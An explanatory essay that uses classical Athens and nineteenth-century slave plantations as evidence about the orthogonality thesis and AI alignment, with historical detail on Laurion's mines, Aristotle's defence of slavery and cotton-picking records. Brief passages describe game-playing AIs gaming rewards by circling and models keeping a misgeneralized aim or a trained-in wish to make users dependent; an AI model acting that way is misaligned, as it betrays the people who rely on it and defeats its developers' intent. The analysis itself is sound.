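# Advanced societies that committed grave wrongs: Athens, the slave economies and Nazi Germany as evidence about AI values

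## The claim that competence and good values can come apart

Classical Athens, the slaveholding economies of the nineteenth-century Americas and Nazi Germany were all advanced for their time, and all three did terrible things to people on a large scale. Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC had philosophers, dramatists and mathematicians whose work people still study, while enslaved miners dug the silver that helped pay for its fleet. Planters in Cuba, Brazil and the southern United States adopted steam engines and new machinery while they bought, sold and inherited the people who did the work. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Germany led the world in science, technology and higher education by the early twentieth century. Between 1933 and 1945, its Nazi government murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people.

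In debates about artificial intelligence, people cite Athens, the slave economies and Nazi Germany as evidence that an AI system could be extremely capable and still pursue ends that most people would find appalling. A society differs greatly from a computer program, but it too has a form of competence and a form of values. Competence is the ability to form accurate beliefs and achieve chosen ends, which for a society means its science, technology and organisation. Values are the ends that an agent or society pursues, and they include whose interests it counts. These societies were competent in this sense and still committed grave wrongs, so competence does not guarantee good values.

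Many people seem to expect competence and good values to go together. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in all. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI system, read about a breakthrough that had sharply raised its intelligence, and then rated it again. They judged it more moral the second time, although the breakthrough concerned only its intelligence.

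### The orthogonality thesis and its two readings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else. For example, an AI system could in principle devote enormous skill to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include wisdom or decency.

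Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The environment can matter too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. The difference matters for an agent living among others who can see its goals and punish it for them.

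Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that high competence and bad values can occur together. He adds in a footnote that this doesn't imply anything about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. But people often take "orthogonal" to mean something stronger, that growing competence does not by itself tend to improve values.

The two claims need different evidence. Imagine a country with 100 clumsy surgeons and 100 brilliant ones, where 20 of the clumsy surgeons and one of the brilliant ones poison patients for money. The brilliant poisoner proves that surgical skill and murder can go together, and a second one would add nothing to the proof. But he is no evidence that skill and murder are unrelated, since a patient in this country is far safer with a brilliant surgeon. Now imagine a second country where 20 surgeons in each group are poisoners, so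 skill and murder are unrelated. A brilliant poisoner could come from either country, so we can't tell from one case whether skill and murder are related. We would need to know the rate of poisoners in each group.

Even the rates would not settle the question, because "by itself" makes the claim causal. The medical schools that teach the most skill may also screen out the most poisoners. Similarly, Myers and Everett report that among current AI models, the more capable ones tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they credit this largely to the safety training that developers deliberately add. They hold that the thesis is fully compatible with such a correlation.

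So each of the three societies can support the possibility claim by itself, provided that it was really competent and its values were really bad. Most of the live disagreement is about the tendency claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the possibility claim but rejects the tendency claim. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he appeals to the outcome of the Second World War and to the record of education in improving people's goals.

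### Why events correct beliefs and leave ends alone

The best-known argument for expecting AI to gain competence faster than good values concerns how developers train it. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a vast body of text through the model and score each prediction by its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the loss. To write, the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

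The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it on examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and use reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The developers choose what to reward, and that choice is separate from how skilled the system becomes at earning the reward. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes this as some evidence for orthogonality in current AI. For instance, game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, and very proficiently, because circling collected points. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose any reward at all and still train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

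Alignment means making an AI system pursue the ends its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long numbered list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. In point 21, he explains why alignment should be harder to achieve than capability. The argument starts with beliefs. A question such as what the environment is really like has one answer, or one small family of answers. A system with a wrong answer makes wrong predictions, which increase the loss that gradient descent reduces during training. Faulty ways of forming beliefs also produce bad predictions, so training tends to correct those too. Even a rather crude training process will therefore push a system towards accurate beliefs.

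For ends, there is no single answer to push a system towards. A system could have any of countless aims, and many of them are stable, meaning that a system with such an aim would choose on reflection to keep it. Dung gives an example in a summary of his article: if my goal is for my football team to win, changing that goal is bad for it, since I might end up playing for the other side. Suppose that a system's aim differs from the one its developers intended, but both aims lead to the same actions in every case the developers test. The loss is low, and nothing in training moves the system's aim closer to the intended one. In a new situation, the two aims may lead to different actions. The system's knowledge of physics still holds there, and the system uses it to pursue the wrong aim. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where "generalize" means to keep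 working outside the situations met in training.

Yudkowsky's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only by how well they passed on their genes, and it produced a species that flies to the Moon and uses contraception. This shows that selection can produce high competence without instilling the goal it selected for. But it is only one case, though a striking one, and the rule about the surgeons applies here too. Any reason to expect the same result again has to come from the theoretical argument.

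*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, restates that argument with two more everyday errors. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. Sooner or later its code will fail or its bridge simulation will behave absurdly, and the model can trace the fault and drop the rule. The second error is a wish to make people psychologically dependent on the model, instilled by training that was meant to instil kindness. The model may notice this wish, but acting on it doesn't produce the kind of failure that exposed the false rule, so whether the model tries to remove the wish depends on what else it values.

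One serious reply is that developers write the loss, so they can penalise bad conduct in as many training examples as they like, and this penalty affects the model just as the penalty for a failed prediction does. Defenders of the argument answer that developers can penalise only the conduct they recognise, and only while they are supervising the model. As Byrnes (2025) explains in *Sharp left turn discourse*, optimists hold that an AI system robustly motivated to be helpful will stay that way in a wide variety of situations, while pessimists question whether anyone has made it robustly motivated in the first place.

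A different reply is that language models always learn facts and values together. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a model trained on human writing absorbs the writers' values along with their knowledge. It will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, because that is how people write. In *Dialogue* (2026), a published exchange on whether AI systems can discover a natural concept of goodness, the researcher known as davidad grants that strategic and moral capabilities can exist separately. But he thinks that the most efficient way to gain strategic capabilities involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes alignment much easier. The other participant doubts that language models have found a natural concept of goodness.

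Heylighen's argument depends heavily on who wrote the training text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text rather than the world itself. If most of the writers defended slavery, a defence of slavery would be the likely continuation, as would any false belief they shared.

The contrast at the heart of Yudkowsky's argument is easy to see in a society. A planter who misjudges the temperature of boiling cane juice gets bad sugar, but he can be wrong about what he may do to the people who cut the cane and still get his sugar. Other people can punish him for it, by revolt, law or war. But a planter who gives up slavery because a navy has cut off the trade is responding to new costs, and his values are quite possibly unchanged.

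### Three explanations of a grievous moral view

Whether a society's crimes are evidence about competence and values depends on why its members found them acceptable. Some may have held false beliefs. A slaveholder who thinks that the people he owns are incapable of running their own lives has made a factual error. If that error is why he accepts slavery, his case is weak evidence for either claim, because his society lacked the relevant competence. Better science would correct the belief and remove this support for the practice, much as doctors stopped bleeding their patients once they learned that it did no good. An optimist about AI could accept all this and expect a better-informed machine to behave better.

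A person can also know that a captive feels pain and grief just as he does, but give this little or no weight because the captive is a foreigner or a Jew. This is a moral error, and learning more about the captive need not correct it. Or a person may believe that a practice is wrong and carry on because he benefits from it. Socrates thought this impossible. As Myers and Everett recall, he held that no one does wrong knowingly, so every apparent case must involve some kind of ignorance. Dung replies to a similar argument about AI that an agent could be excellent at writing ethics papers and remain quite unmoved by them. Some philosophers would say that such an agent makes no genuine moral judgements, but its conduct would be the same either way.

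These explanations overlap in real people. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, voiced ambivalence about slavery in his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, but Robin (2012) points out in *Thomas Jefferson* that the same book contains long and disturbing passages on the nature of Black people. Such beliefs may also follow from the practice of slavery. If people who profit from slavery adopt whatever theory excuses it, refuting that theory will mostly send them looking for another. A useful check is to ask how they responded to contrary evidence, and whether people with the same evidence but no money at stake drew the same conclusions.

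### Judging the cases

Calling these practices wrong does not require settling whether there are objective moral truths. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of moral claims, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist. About 26% accepted or leaned towards its denial. People on both sides condemn slavery and genocide. Bostrom's thesis is also meant to hold even if there are moral facts, because an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The comparison with AI requires only that nobody should want a powerful system to have the values behind these practices. The risk of condemning the past merely for differing from the present matters most for claims about moral progress. It matters less for these practices, since the people who suffered them had every reason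 to object at the time.

The same five questions apply to Athens, the slave economies and Nazi Germany:

1. What could the society do? A reputation for brilliance is too vague; the evidence has to be particular discoveries, machines or feats of organisation.
2. What did it do to people, and to how many?
3. Did the same people do both? A geometer and a slave trader who merely lived in the same city are weaker evidence than an engineer who used slave labour to build what he designed.
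4. Which explanation fits: false beliefs, a narrow view of who counts, or gain pursued in knowledge of the wrong?
5. What ended the practice? If people gave it up as they learned more, that counts against the tendency claim. If it lasted until an army arrived, then their competence had not corrected it by that date, though it might have done so later.

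## Classical Athens: mathematics, silver mines and slavery

In 432 BC, the Athenian astronomer Meton introduced a cycle for keeping the months in step with the seasons. Twelve lunar months fall about eleven days short of a year, so in a calendar that follows only the Moon, a midsummer festival soon arrives in spring. Meton based his cycle on the 235 lunar months that fit almost exactly into 19 years. He gave this period 6,940 days, which makes the average month less than two minutes too long and the average year about half an hour too long. Babylonian astronomers also used a 19-year cycle, and Meton may have learned it from them.

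A generation later, Theaetetus of Athens studied lengths that no fraction can express. In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, his teacher has proved case by case that a square has a side of this kind if its area is a non-square number from 3 to 17. Theaetetus wants a rule for every number, and later writers credit him with proving one. In modern notation, suppose that √*n* equals *p*/*q* in lowest terms, so that *p*² = *nq*². If *q* were more than 1, some prime number would divide it. That prime would also divide *p*² and therefore *p*, so the fraction would not be in lowest terms. So *q* must be 1, and √*n* can be written as a fraction only when it is a whole number.

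Eudoxus, who came from Cnidus in Asia Minor and taught in Athens for a time, worked out what it means for two such lengths to have the same ratio as two others. He defined *a* to be to *b* as *c* is to *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* is greater than, equal to or less than *nb* exactly when *mc* is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than *nd*. This definition doesn't require the ratio to be a fraction. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind used much the same idea to define the real numbers.

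These men lived among slaves, and Plato left four slaves to his heir in his will, but enslaving people did not require mathematics such as the theory of proportion. The silver mines are better evidence about how competence relates to values, because the same business used both engineering and slave labor.

### The mines at Laurion

Laurion is a hilly district in the south-east of Attica, the territory of Athens. Miners there had to sink shafts about 100 metres deep to reach some of the richest ore. Processing the ore took a lot of water, which the district lacked for much of the year. Builders therefore made hundreds of large cisterns to store rain and sealed them with waterproof mortar.

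Workers crushed and ground the ore, then washed it on tables lined with the same mortar. *Lavrion*, a guide to the remains, explains that the heavy ore sank while the water carried the lighter waste into a settling tank, and that the workers then reused the water. Smelting produced lead containing a little silver. When workers heated this metal in a blast of air, the lead turned into an oxide they could remove, leaving the silver.

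The mines made Athens rich enough to build the fleet that defeated the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC. *Lavreotiki*, a short history of the district, credits the miners with the Parthenon too, although Athens also had its allies' tribute to spend. Nobody knows who devised the shafts, cisterns and mortar. Engineers may have come from older mining regions, such as Thrace and the island of Siphnos.

Most of the miners were slaves. *A labyrinth of silver mines uncovered on the shores of the Aegean* (Morton, 2016) describes how archaeologists explored the galleries under Thorikos, a town in the district, after using a drone to locate remains on the surface. They found tool marks, oil lamps and graffiti. Their leader, Denis Morin, described smothering heat and air so poor that the team had to keep checking the oxygen, according to the caving website Darkness Below. Archaeology's *Greece’s Ancient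 Silver-Mining Infrastructure Studied* (2016) puts the temperature at only about 70°F (21°C), which is comfortable at rest but much less so for a man breaking hard rock in a cramped tunnel.

No account by a miner survives, but ancient writers also described the mines as unhealthy. In the *Memorabilia*, a collection of Socratic conversations, Socrates talks to a young politician who has never visited the mines and offers him the excuse that people call the district unhealthy. Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, says that most of the miners were criminals or foreigners, and that their masters kept some of them in chains until they died in damp and unhealthy spots.

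### How many people Athens enslaved

Only two ancient figures survive for the slave population of Athens. Akrigg (2019), in *Population Size 2*, traces the more famous one to a writer called Ctesicles, who reported that a census in the late fourth century BC counted 21,000 Athenians, 10,000 metics (free foreign residents) and 400,000 *oiketai*, which translators usually render as "slaves". The other comes from the orator Hyperides, who proposed conscripting "150,000 or more" slaves after a military defeat. He was counting only men fit to fight, so his total for all slaves would have been about as large as Ctesicles' 400,000.

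Historians have doubted the figure of 400,000 slaves since David Hume attacked it in the eighteenth century. Two scholars still defended it in the 1930s, and Gomme, a historian of the Athenian population, answered them. The figure would mean 19 slaves for every citizen. The same ancient passage gives 470,000 slaves to Aegina, a small island near Athens, and Hansen (2006) calculates that this would mean about 5,500 slaves per square kilometre. He dismisses all such figures as guesses. Van Wees (2011), in *Demetrius and Draco*, argues that the census counted members of households, including free people. If he is right, the number could be roughly correct, but we still could not use it to work out how many slaves there were.

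Modern estimates of the number of slaves in Athens run from about 20,000 to 115,000, depending largely on what each historian accepts as evidence. A. H. M. Jones proposed 20,000 to 30,000 because he found few kinds of work that certainly employed large numbers of slaves. He gave little weight to the comedies in which even poor households have slaves, since well-off men wrote them and slaves were a stock source of jokes. Gomme estimated about 115,000 for 431 BC. He assumed that nearly every citizen and metic (resident foreigner) who could afford armour might own a male attendant. He also took literally Thucydides' report in *The Peloponnesian War* that more than 20,000 slaves escaped during the later years of Athens's war with Sparta. Akrigg suspects that "20,000" simply meant "lots". Rachel Sargent added up estimates for homes, farms, mines and workshops and reached a total of between 70,000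 and 100,000.

The lowest estimates of the number of slaves in Athens are probably too low. Akrigg starts from the armed forces of 431 BC. Athens could send out about 200 warships, each with a crew of roughly 200, and the evidence suggests that a third of the crews were slaves, which makes about 13,000 men. The soldiers had at least another 5,000 or 6,000 slaves to carry their equipment, and quite possibly twice as many. The city itself owned about 1,000 slaves, and the lowest serious estimate for the mines at their peak is 11,000. Together these come to more than 30,000 able-bodied men, not counting women, children or the craftsmen whose owners kept them at home. Other estimates for the mines go up to 30,000.

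### Nicias's thousand men

Xenophon reports in *Ways and Means* that Nicias once owned a thousand men in the mines and leased them to a Thracian named Sosias for one obol per man per day. Nicias was a leading general and politician, and Greeks of his time knew him as unusually pious.

Six obols made a drachma, and 6,000 drachmas made a talent. Nicias's rent of a thousand obols a day therefore came to 10 talents over a year of 360 days, or about 10.1 over 365. Xenophon evidently used the shorter year, because *Ways and Means* puts the income from 6,000 slaves, at an obol a day each, at 60 talents. A labourer might earn three obols a day, so Nicias's rent equalled the wages of about 333 free workers.

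Sosias also had to replace, at his own expense, any miner who died or escaped, so Nicias lost nothing. Akrigg gives 180 drachmas as a typical price for a slave, about three years' rent for a miner at 60 drachmas a year. That gave Sosias some reason to keep the men alive, though he could also earn more by driving them harder. Akrigg thinks that because the miners had no long-term prospects, neither the owners nor the lessees cared much about their future.

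Xenophon admired the arrangement and wanted the city to copy it. He proposed that Athens buy slaves and lease them to the mines until "there were three for every citizen". The city would start with 1,200 and use the rent to buy more, and he expected it to have 6,000 within five or six years. His estimate is correct if a slave cost 180 drachmas, because a year's rent from three slaves would then buy a fourth. The number would grow by a third each year and reach 6,000 after about 5.6 years.

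Xenophon explains at the start of the work that some Athenian leaders admitted treating other Greek cities unjustly in order to feed poor citizens at home. He wanted a fairer way to feed these citizens, but his remedy would have put thousands more slaves to work in the mines. He replies to several objections, such as whether enough lessees would come forward, and none concerns the slaves' own interests. This looks much more like a narrow view of who counts morally than a mistake about the facts.

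### Mytilene and Melos

Athenians could be just as calculating about free Greeks. Mytilene, the chief city of the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC and surrendered the following year. In anger, the assembly of Athenian citizens voted to kill every man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. Many regretted the decision the next day, and the assembly met again.

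Thucydides gives a speech from each side. Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, argued that the Mytileneans deserved to die and that killing them would deter other cities from rebelling. He warned the Athenians against pity. His opponent Diodotus refused to discuss what the Mytileneans deserved. He argued that the threat of death does not deter cities from rebelling, because they rebel expecting to win. But once rebels know that surrender means death, they will hold out to the end, leaving Athens with an expensive siege and a ruined city that pays no tribute. He added that the common people of Mytilene had forced the surrender as soon as they had weapons, and that killing them would teach the common people elsewhere to side with the rebels.

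Diodotus narrowly won the vote. A second ship set off about a day and a night behind the first, and its crew ate at their oars and slept in turns. It arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the order to kill. Athens still executed more than a thousand men it held responsible for the revolt and divided most of the island's land among Athenian shareholders.

This debate does not establish that Athenians cared only about advantage, though people often cite it for that claim. Thucydides reports that the citizens reopened the question because they were shocked at the "horrid cruelty" of what they had done. Diodotus may have shared their shock but hidden it because Cleon had just ridiculed pity as a weakness. Thucydides also admits that he could not record speeches word for word and made the speakers say what he thought the occasion demanded.

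Athens's treatment of Melos in 416 BC is harder to excuse. The Melians had taken no part in the war at first, and became openly hostile only after Athens plundered their land. When Athens sent an army, its envoys told the Melians to leave justice out of the discussion, because "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians offered to stay neutral, but the envoys replied that accepting this would make Athens look weak to its subjects. After a siege, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed all the men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to settle the island.

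Thucydides was in exile by then and cannot have heard the conversation, so he may have invented the envoys' frankness, but the killing and the sale are not in doubt. If the speeches are roughly right, the Athenians decided both cases by what would best preserve their empire. That led them to spare most of the people of Mytilene but to carry out a massacre at Melos. Better reasoning about the empire's interests would have saved the Melians only if the empire had stood to gain from sparing them.

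### Aristotle's defence of slavery

The fullest defence of slavery to survive from Greece is by Aristotle, who was a metic from the north and ran a school in Athens. He invented formal logic and dissected animals with great care. In the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*, he asks whether anybody is a slave by nature, and answers in four steps:

1. Nobody can live well without tools, and some tools are alive. A slave is a living possession, and belongs wholly to the master.
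2. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys, and both are better off when the better part rules. Aristotle's examples include soul and body, people and tame animals, and men and women.
3. Some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul. The best they can do is bodily work. They can follow another person's reasoning but have none of their own, and later in the book he says that a slave has no power of deliberation at all.
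4. These people are slaves by nature, and for them slavery is "both expedient and right".

Aristotle reports that some people disagreed with him, holding that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He adds that many legal experts attacked the custom that prisoners of war belong to the victors. He names none of these opponents, but one sentence survives from a speech by the rhetorician Alcidamas (*Works & Fragments*): God left everyone free, and nature has made nobody a slave. Alcidamas was defending the independence of the Messenians, Greeks whom Sparta had held in bondage for centuries, so he may not have been thinking of the Thracians and Syrians in Athenian homes, though his words make no exception for them. An optimist could fairly point out that the rhetoricians and philosophers who questioned slavery came from the same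 learned culture as Aristotle, but as far as anyone knows, they persuaded no Greek city to abolish it.

Even if all four steps were sound, they would justify very little of the slavery Aristotle saw around him. They apply only to people who cannot reason for themselves, and he has no reliable way to identify such people. He writes that nature intends slaves to have strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that "the opposite often happens", and nobody can see a soul. Ancestry is not a reliable guide either, because good parents do not always have good children. Most slaves were born to slaves or came from war, raids and trade, and raiders took whoever they could catch. Aristotle grants that even a person of the highest rank could be captured and sold. By his own account, then, Athenians must have been holding many people wrongly, yet he does not ask anyone to free them.

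There was also plenty of evidence against the third step. Athenian slaves worked as clerks, bankers' agents and skilled craftsmen. According to a story that the online library Ellopos repeats, Nicias paid a talent for a slave to oversee his mines, more than 30 times the price of an ordinary slave. A buyer would hardly pay that much for a man who cannot deliberate. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy with no schooling how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy first doubles the side, then tries one and a half times its length, and after a good deal of prompting sees that he should build the new square on the diagonal. Aristotle had spent 20 years in Plato's school. Later in the *Politics*, he advises masters to offer their slaves freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if slavery is good for them.

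One passage in Aristotle suggests a simpler reason for slavery, that masters kept slaves because there was work to do. He remarks that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He meant this as a fantasy, like the legendary statues that walked by themselves. But if slavery were for the good of people who cannot run their own lives, they would need masters just as much in a world of automatic looms.

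### Necessary, but not just

In *Shame and Necessity*, Williams (1993) argues that most Greeks thought slavery was necessary and did not generally try to show that it was just. Their way of life depended on it, and enslavement was terrible luck that could happen to anyone whose city lost a war. Free people hoped to escape it and otherwise gave the matter little thought. On this reading, Aristotle was unusual in also wanting slavery to be fair. He held that society has certain roles to fill and that, in Williams's phrase, "nature provides the casting" (quoted in Philobiblon's *Women and the ancient Greeks*).

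The plays Athenians watched support Williams. Engelsberg Ideas' *Slave-owning was democracy's original sin* points out that playwrights decades before Aristotle showed slaves as victims of bad luck, and often as cleverer and nobler than their owners. Philemon, a comic playwright somewhat younger than Aristotle, has a character say that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else and that only chance has enslaved his body.

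On Williams's reading, Athens is stronger evidence that competence does not correct values, because the audience at these plays already knew that slaves were ordinary people and still had slaves serve them at home. If most Athenians had instead believed Aristotle's theory, one could blame slavery on bad psychology and expect better psychology to end it. A machine with the morals of those Athenians would already have the relevant facts about slaves, so learning more about them would not correct its values.

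However, the claim that slavery was necessary is a factual one, and it could be wrong. Free men did most of the work on the great temples and the painted pottery, and free labourers worked on farms for wages. Athens could surely have managed with far fewer slaves. It would have been poorer, or at least its citizens would have had less leisure, and more of them would have had to work for one another, which many Athenians found degrading. So slavery was necessary mainly for a way of life that the citizens did not intend to give up. An economist could have told them how much wealth and leisure they would lose without slaves, but not that the slaves' freedom was worth that loss. The silver mines are the hardest case for the optimist, because free men hardly competed for that work.

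### Did slavery hold Athens back?

Competence and values might also be connected if slavery made ancient societies less capable, so that a society with better values would eventually have overtaken them. Moses Finley (1965) made the best-known version of this case in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World*. He argued that the Greeks and Romans were superb at theory but produced few important inventions in a thousand years and were slow to use the ones they had. He put this down to a society in which slaves and other dependent people did much of the work, while the educated rich looked down on manual labour and spent their money on land and status. The rich therefore had little reason to think about making work more productive.

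Kevin Greene replied in *Technological Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2000) that Finley had relied too heavily on upper-class authors, who rarely wrote about workshops, and had judged antiquity by the standard of the Industrial Revolution. Archaeologists had since found many more watermills than expected, along with improved presses, new ways of making glass and very large mining works, none of which slavery had prevented.

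Most of Greene's examples are later than classical Athens, but Laurion supports him up to a point. An industry that ran on slaves adopted deep shafts, waterproof cisterns and efficient washing tables while slaves were cheap. These improvements saved water and opened up deeper ore, but none of them replaced workers with hammers, as Finley would have predicted. Ore-crushing devices are a possible exception, since the finds at Laurion range from simple grinding stones to heavy rolling mills and perhaps a mechanical stamp. If they came into use in that order, the owners were saving labour too, but archaeologists cannot date them well enough to be sure.

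Even if Finley was right and slavery kept the ancient world from making some inventions, the harm to society was slow, and no Athenian could have noticed the missing inventions. The mines closed around 300 BC because the ore had become poorer and the city's minting of coins had collapsed. They were later worked again, and the slave miners revolted twice, in about 135–133 BC and about 104–100 BC, according to EBSCO's article on Laurion.

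## Cotton and sugar: improving technology on slave plantations

Economists can track how fast enslaved workers picked American cotton from 1801 to 1862, whereas nobody knows how much ore an enslaved miner at Laurion dug in a day or whether later miners dug more. The cotton figures come from surviving plantation books. On many plantations, the overseer weighed each worker's cotton every evening during the harvest and recorded the weight.

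Picking speed limited the size of the cotton crop. Eli Whitney's 1793 gin, which pulled cotton fibre off the seeds, made it cheap to clean the kind of cotton that grew inland. But every attempt to build a picking machine before the Civil War failed. In the early years, a worker could plant and hoe about twice as much cotton as he could pick.

In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, the economists Olmstead and Rhode (2008) gathered 704,800 daily cotton-picking records for about 6,200 enslaved people on 142 plantations. For Upland cotton, the ordinary inland crop, their trend line rises from 28.1 pounds per picker per day in 1801 to 114.2 pounds in 1862, which is about a fourfold increase, or 2.3% a year. The starting figure is uncertain because only 31 of the 509 harvests in the data came before 1820. After they adjusted for the number of pickers,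 the share of men among them, the season and the region, the increase was still 3.2-fold.

### Seeds from Mexico

Olmstead and Rhode credit most of this gain to new varieties of cotton. In 1806, Walter Burling brought seeds from Mexico City to Natchez, on the Mississippi, and gave some to his neighbour William Dunbar. Fresh Mexican seed produced only about half a crop there in its first year or two, so planters saved seed from the best plants and crossed the Mexican cotton with older varieties. The new cotton had large bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, which opened so wide that the cotton hung out and a picker could take more with each movement of the hand. In the 1820s, Rush Nutt of Rodney, Mississippi, bred a variety called Petit Gulf, which ripened earlier and dropped less of its fibre on the ground.

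The breeders knew no genetics, but they worked methodically. From 1839, Henry Vick of Vicksburg had his most able slaves pick only the finest bolls from the best plants. He ginned this cotton separately and sowed its seed in isolated fields so that other varieties could not pollinate the plants. In 1843 he noticed an exceptional plant on another planter's land, and within a few years he was selling its descendants. Some planters paid ten cents for one seed of another new variety.

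Olmstead and Rhode found that picking rates rose by about 1.9% a year even within individual plantations, so better land does not explain the whole increase. The strongest evidence comes from Lewis Stirling's plantation in Louisiana, where in 1847 the pickers harvested a variety called Mastodon on four of 86 days. Olmstead and Rhode followed the same 58 people through the season and, after adjusting for the date, found that they picked 32% more on the Mastodon days, although the overseer and his use of the whip were presumably much the same throughout.

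At the Oakland plantation, also in Louisiana, slaves picking an older variety in the 1810s averaged 74 pounds a day in October. In October 1866, 20 freed men and women there averaged 157 pounds a day, probably of a Mexican hybrid. This shows that people could pick at twice the old rate without being slaves. It does not show that coercion made no difference, because the 1866 figure covers only two days and picking rates on other plantations fell just after the war.

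### Quotas and the whip

The historian Edward Baptist accepts that picking speed rose but disputes the cause. *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (Baptist 2016) begins with Charles Ball, whom a trader marched in chains from Maryland to South Carolina in 1805. Ball picked 38 pounds on his first day, which became his minimum, and he expected a whipping if he picked less. About 20 years later, a Mississippi planter told Israel Campbell to pick at least 100 pounds a day and threatened him with a lash for every pound he fell short. Campbell picked about 90 and hid in a hut, but the planter soon came to the doorway with a lantern, a bullwhip and four stakes.

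About 50 former slaves left similar accounts of quotas and whippings. Once people could meet a quota, the overseer raised it. Baptist argues that this forced them to invent faster ways of picking, such as using both hands equally well, and that the owners took the gain through the next increase. He also cites India, where the British brought American seeds, gins and even planters, but not American slavery, and the cotton still could not compete. He adds that picking rates apparently stopped rising after slavery ended in the United States.

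Baptist had made much the same case in his 2014 book, *The Half Has Never Been Told*, and Olmstead attacked it in the *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015). One person's picking could vary by 30% or more from one day to the next, depending on the weather and the ripeness of the crop, so overseers must have lowered quotas as well as raised them. Owners in 1800 also had whips and were willing to use them, and Olmstead doubts that they would have settled for a quarter of what their successors got. He adds that output per slave hardly rose in rice, tobacco or Sea Island cotton, a long-fibred kind grown along the coast, although those planters had whips too.

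Baptist's reply, *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), deals with Sea Island cotton. Planters who grew it used the task system, in which slaves could stop for the day once they had finished a fixed amount of work, and slave communities resisted any increase in that amount. Inland, people had to pick until dark. This objection is fair and also applies to rice, but not to tobacco, since Baptist himself describes the tobacco workers of Virginia and Maryland as labouring in gangs.

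His evidence from India is weaker than it looks, because the seed explanation would also account for the failure there. Mexican cotton did badly in Mississippi until planters adapted it to the climate, so there was no reason to expect Mississippi cotton to thrive in India straight away.

A picker's daily total depends on how hard he works and on how much cotton each movement brings in. Fear could keep effort near its limit in every decade, but to produce a fourfold rise it would have had to make people work faster and faster for 60 years. The sociologist John Clegg objects that Baptist has no direct evidence that new methods of coercion or picking spread between plantations. So the seeds probably explain most of the growth, while violence explains why people worked at such a pace for no pay. Olmstead and Rhode acknowledge the violence, citing a Louisiana planter who several times had all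 his pickers whipped because the total was too low.

On either account, the planters became more competent and used that competence to get more out of the people they owned. Better cotton also made those people more expensive. The real price of a young enslaved man rose by about 1.9% a year from 1804 to 1860, nearly tripling. The new varieties suited the rich soils of the Mississippi Valley, and slaveholders moved about a million people there from the older states, separating many of them from their families. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (2010), American cotton output grew about sixtyfold between 1800 and 1860.

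### Putting a value on people

Planters also kept accounts of the workers themselves. Thomas Affleck, a Scottish-born planter and former bank bookkeeper, began publishing his *Plantation Record and Account Book* in the 1840s. *Slavery's Scientific Management* (Rosenthal, 2016) describes the 15 printed forms in the cotton edition, which covered each person's daily picking, births and deaths, tools, livestock and the weight of every bale. The overseer's weights had to match the owner's weights at the time of sale, which made cheating harder. The last form was an annual balance sheet that a planter could complete using only addition and subtraction.

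One form listed the slaves at the beginning and end of the year. According to Bunk's *Plantations Practiced Modern Management*, the planter appraised his slaves at their market price, compared the result with the earlier appraisal, and made an allowance for interest, which Affleck recommended setting at 6%. A planter who valued his slaves at $40,000 in January and $41,000 in December would record a gain of $1,000 and an interest charge of $2,400, roughly what he could have earned by lending out the $40,000. A child who lived another year usually raised the total. A worker who was growing old or had lost a hand in the gin lowered it through depreciation.

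Rosenthal told Marketplace (2018) that Affleck gave planters special instructions for these calculations. Some scholars date the spread of depreciation to railway companies decades later, in the late nineteenth century. Planters also measured labour in "prime hands", counting a strong adult as one and a child or an old person as a fraction, so that they could compare workforces of different ages.

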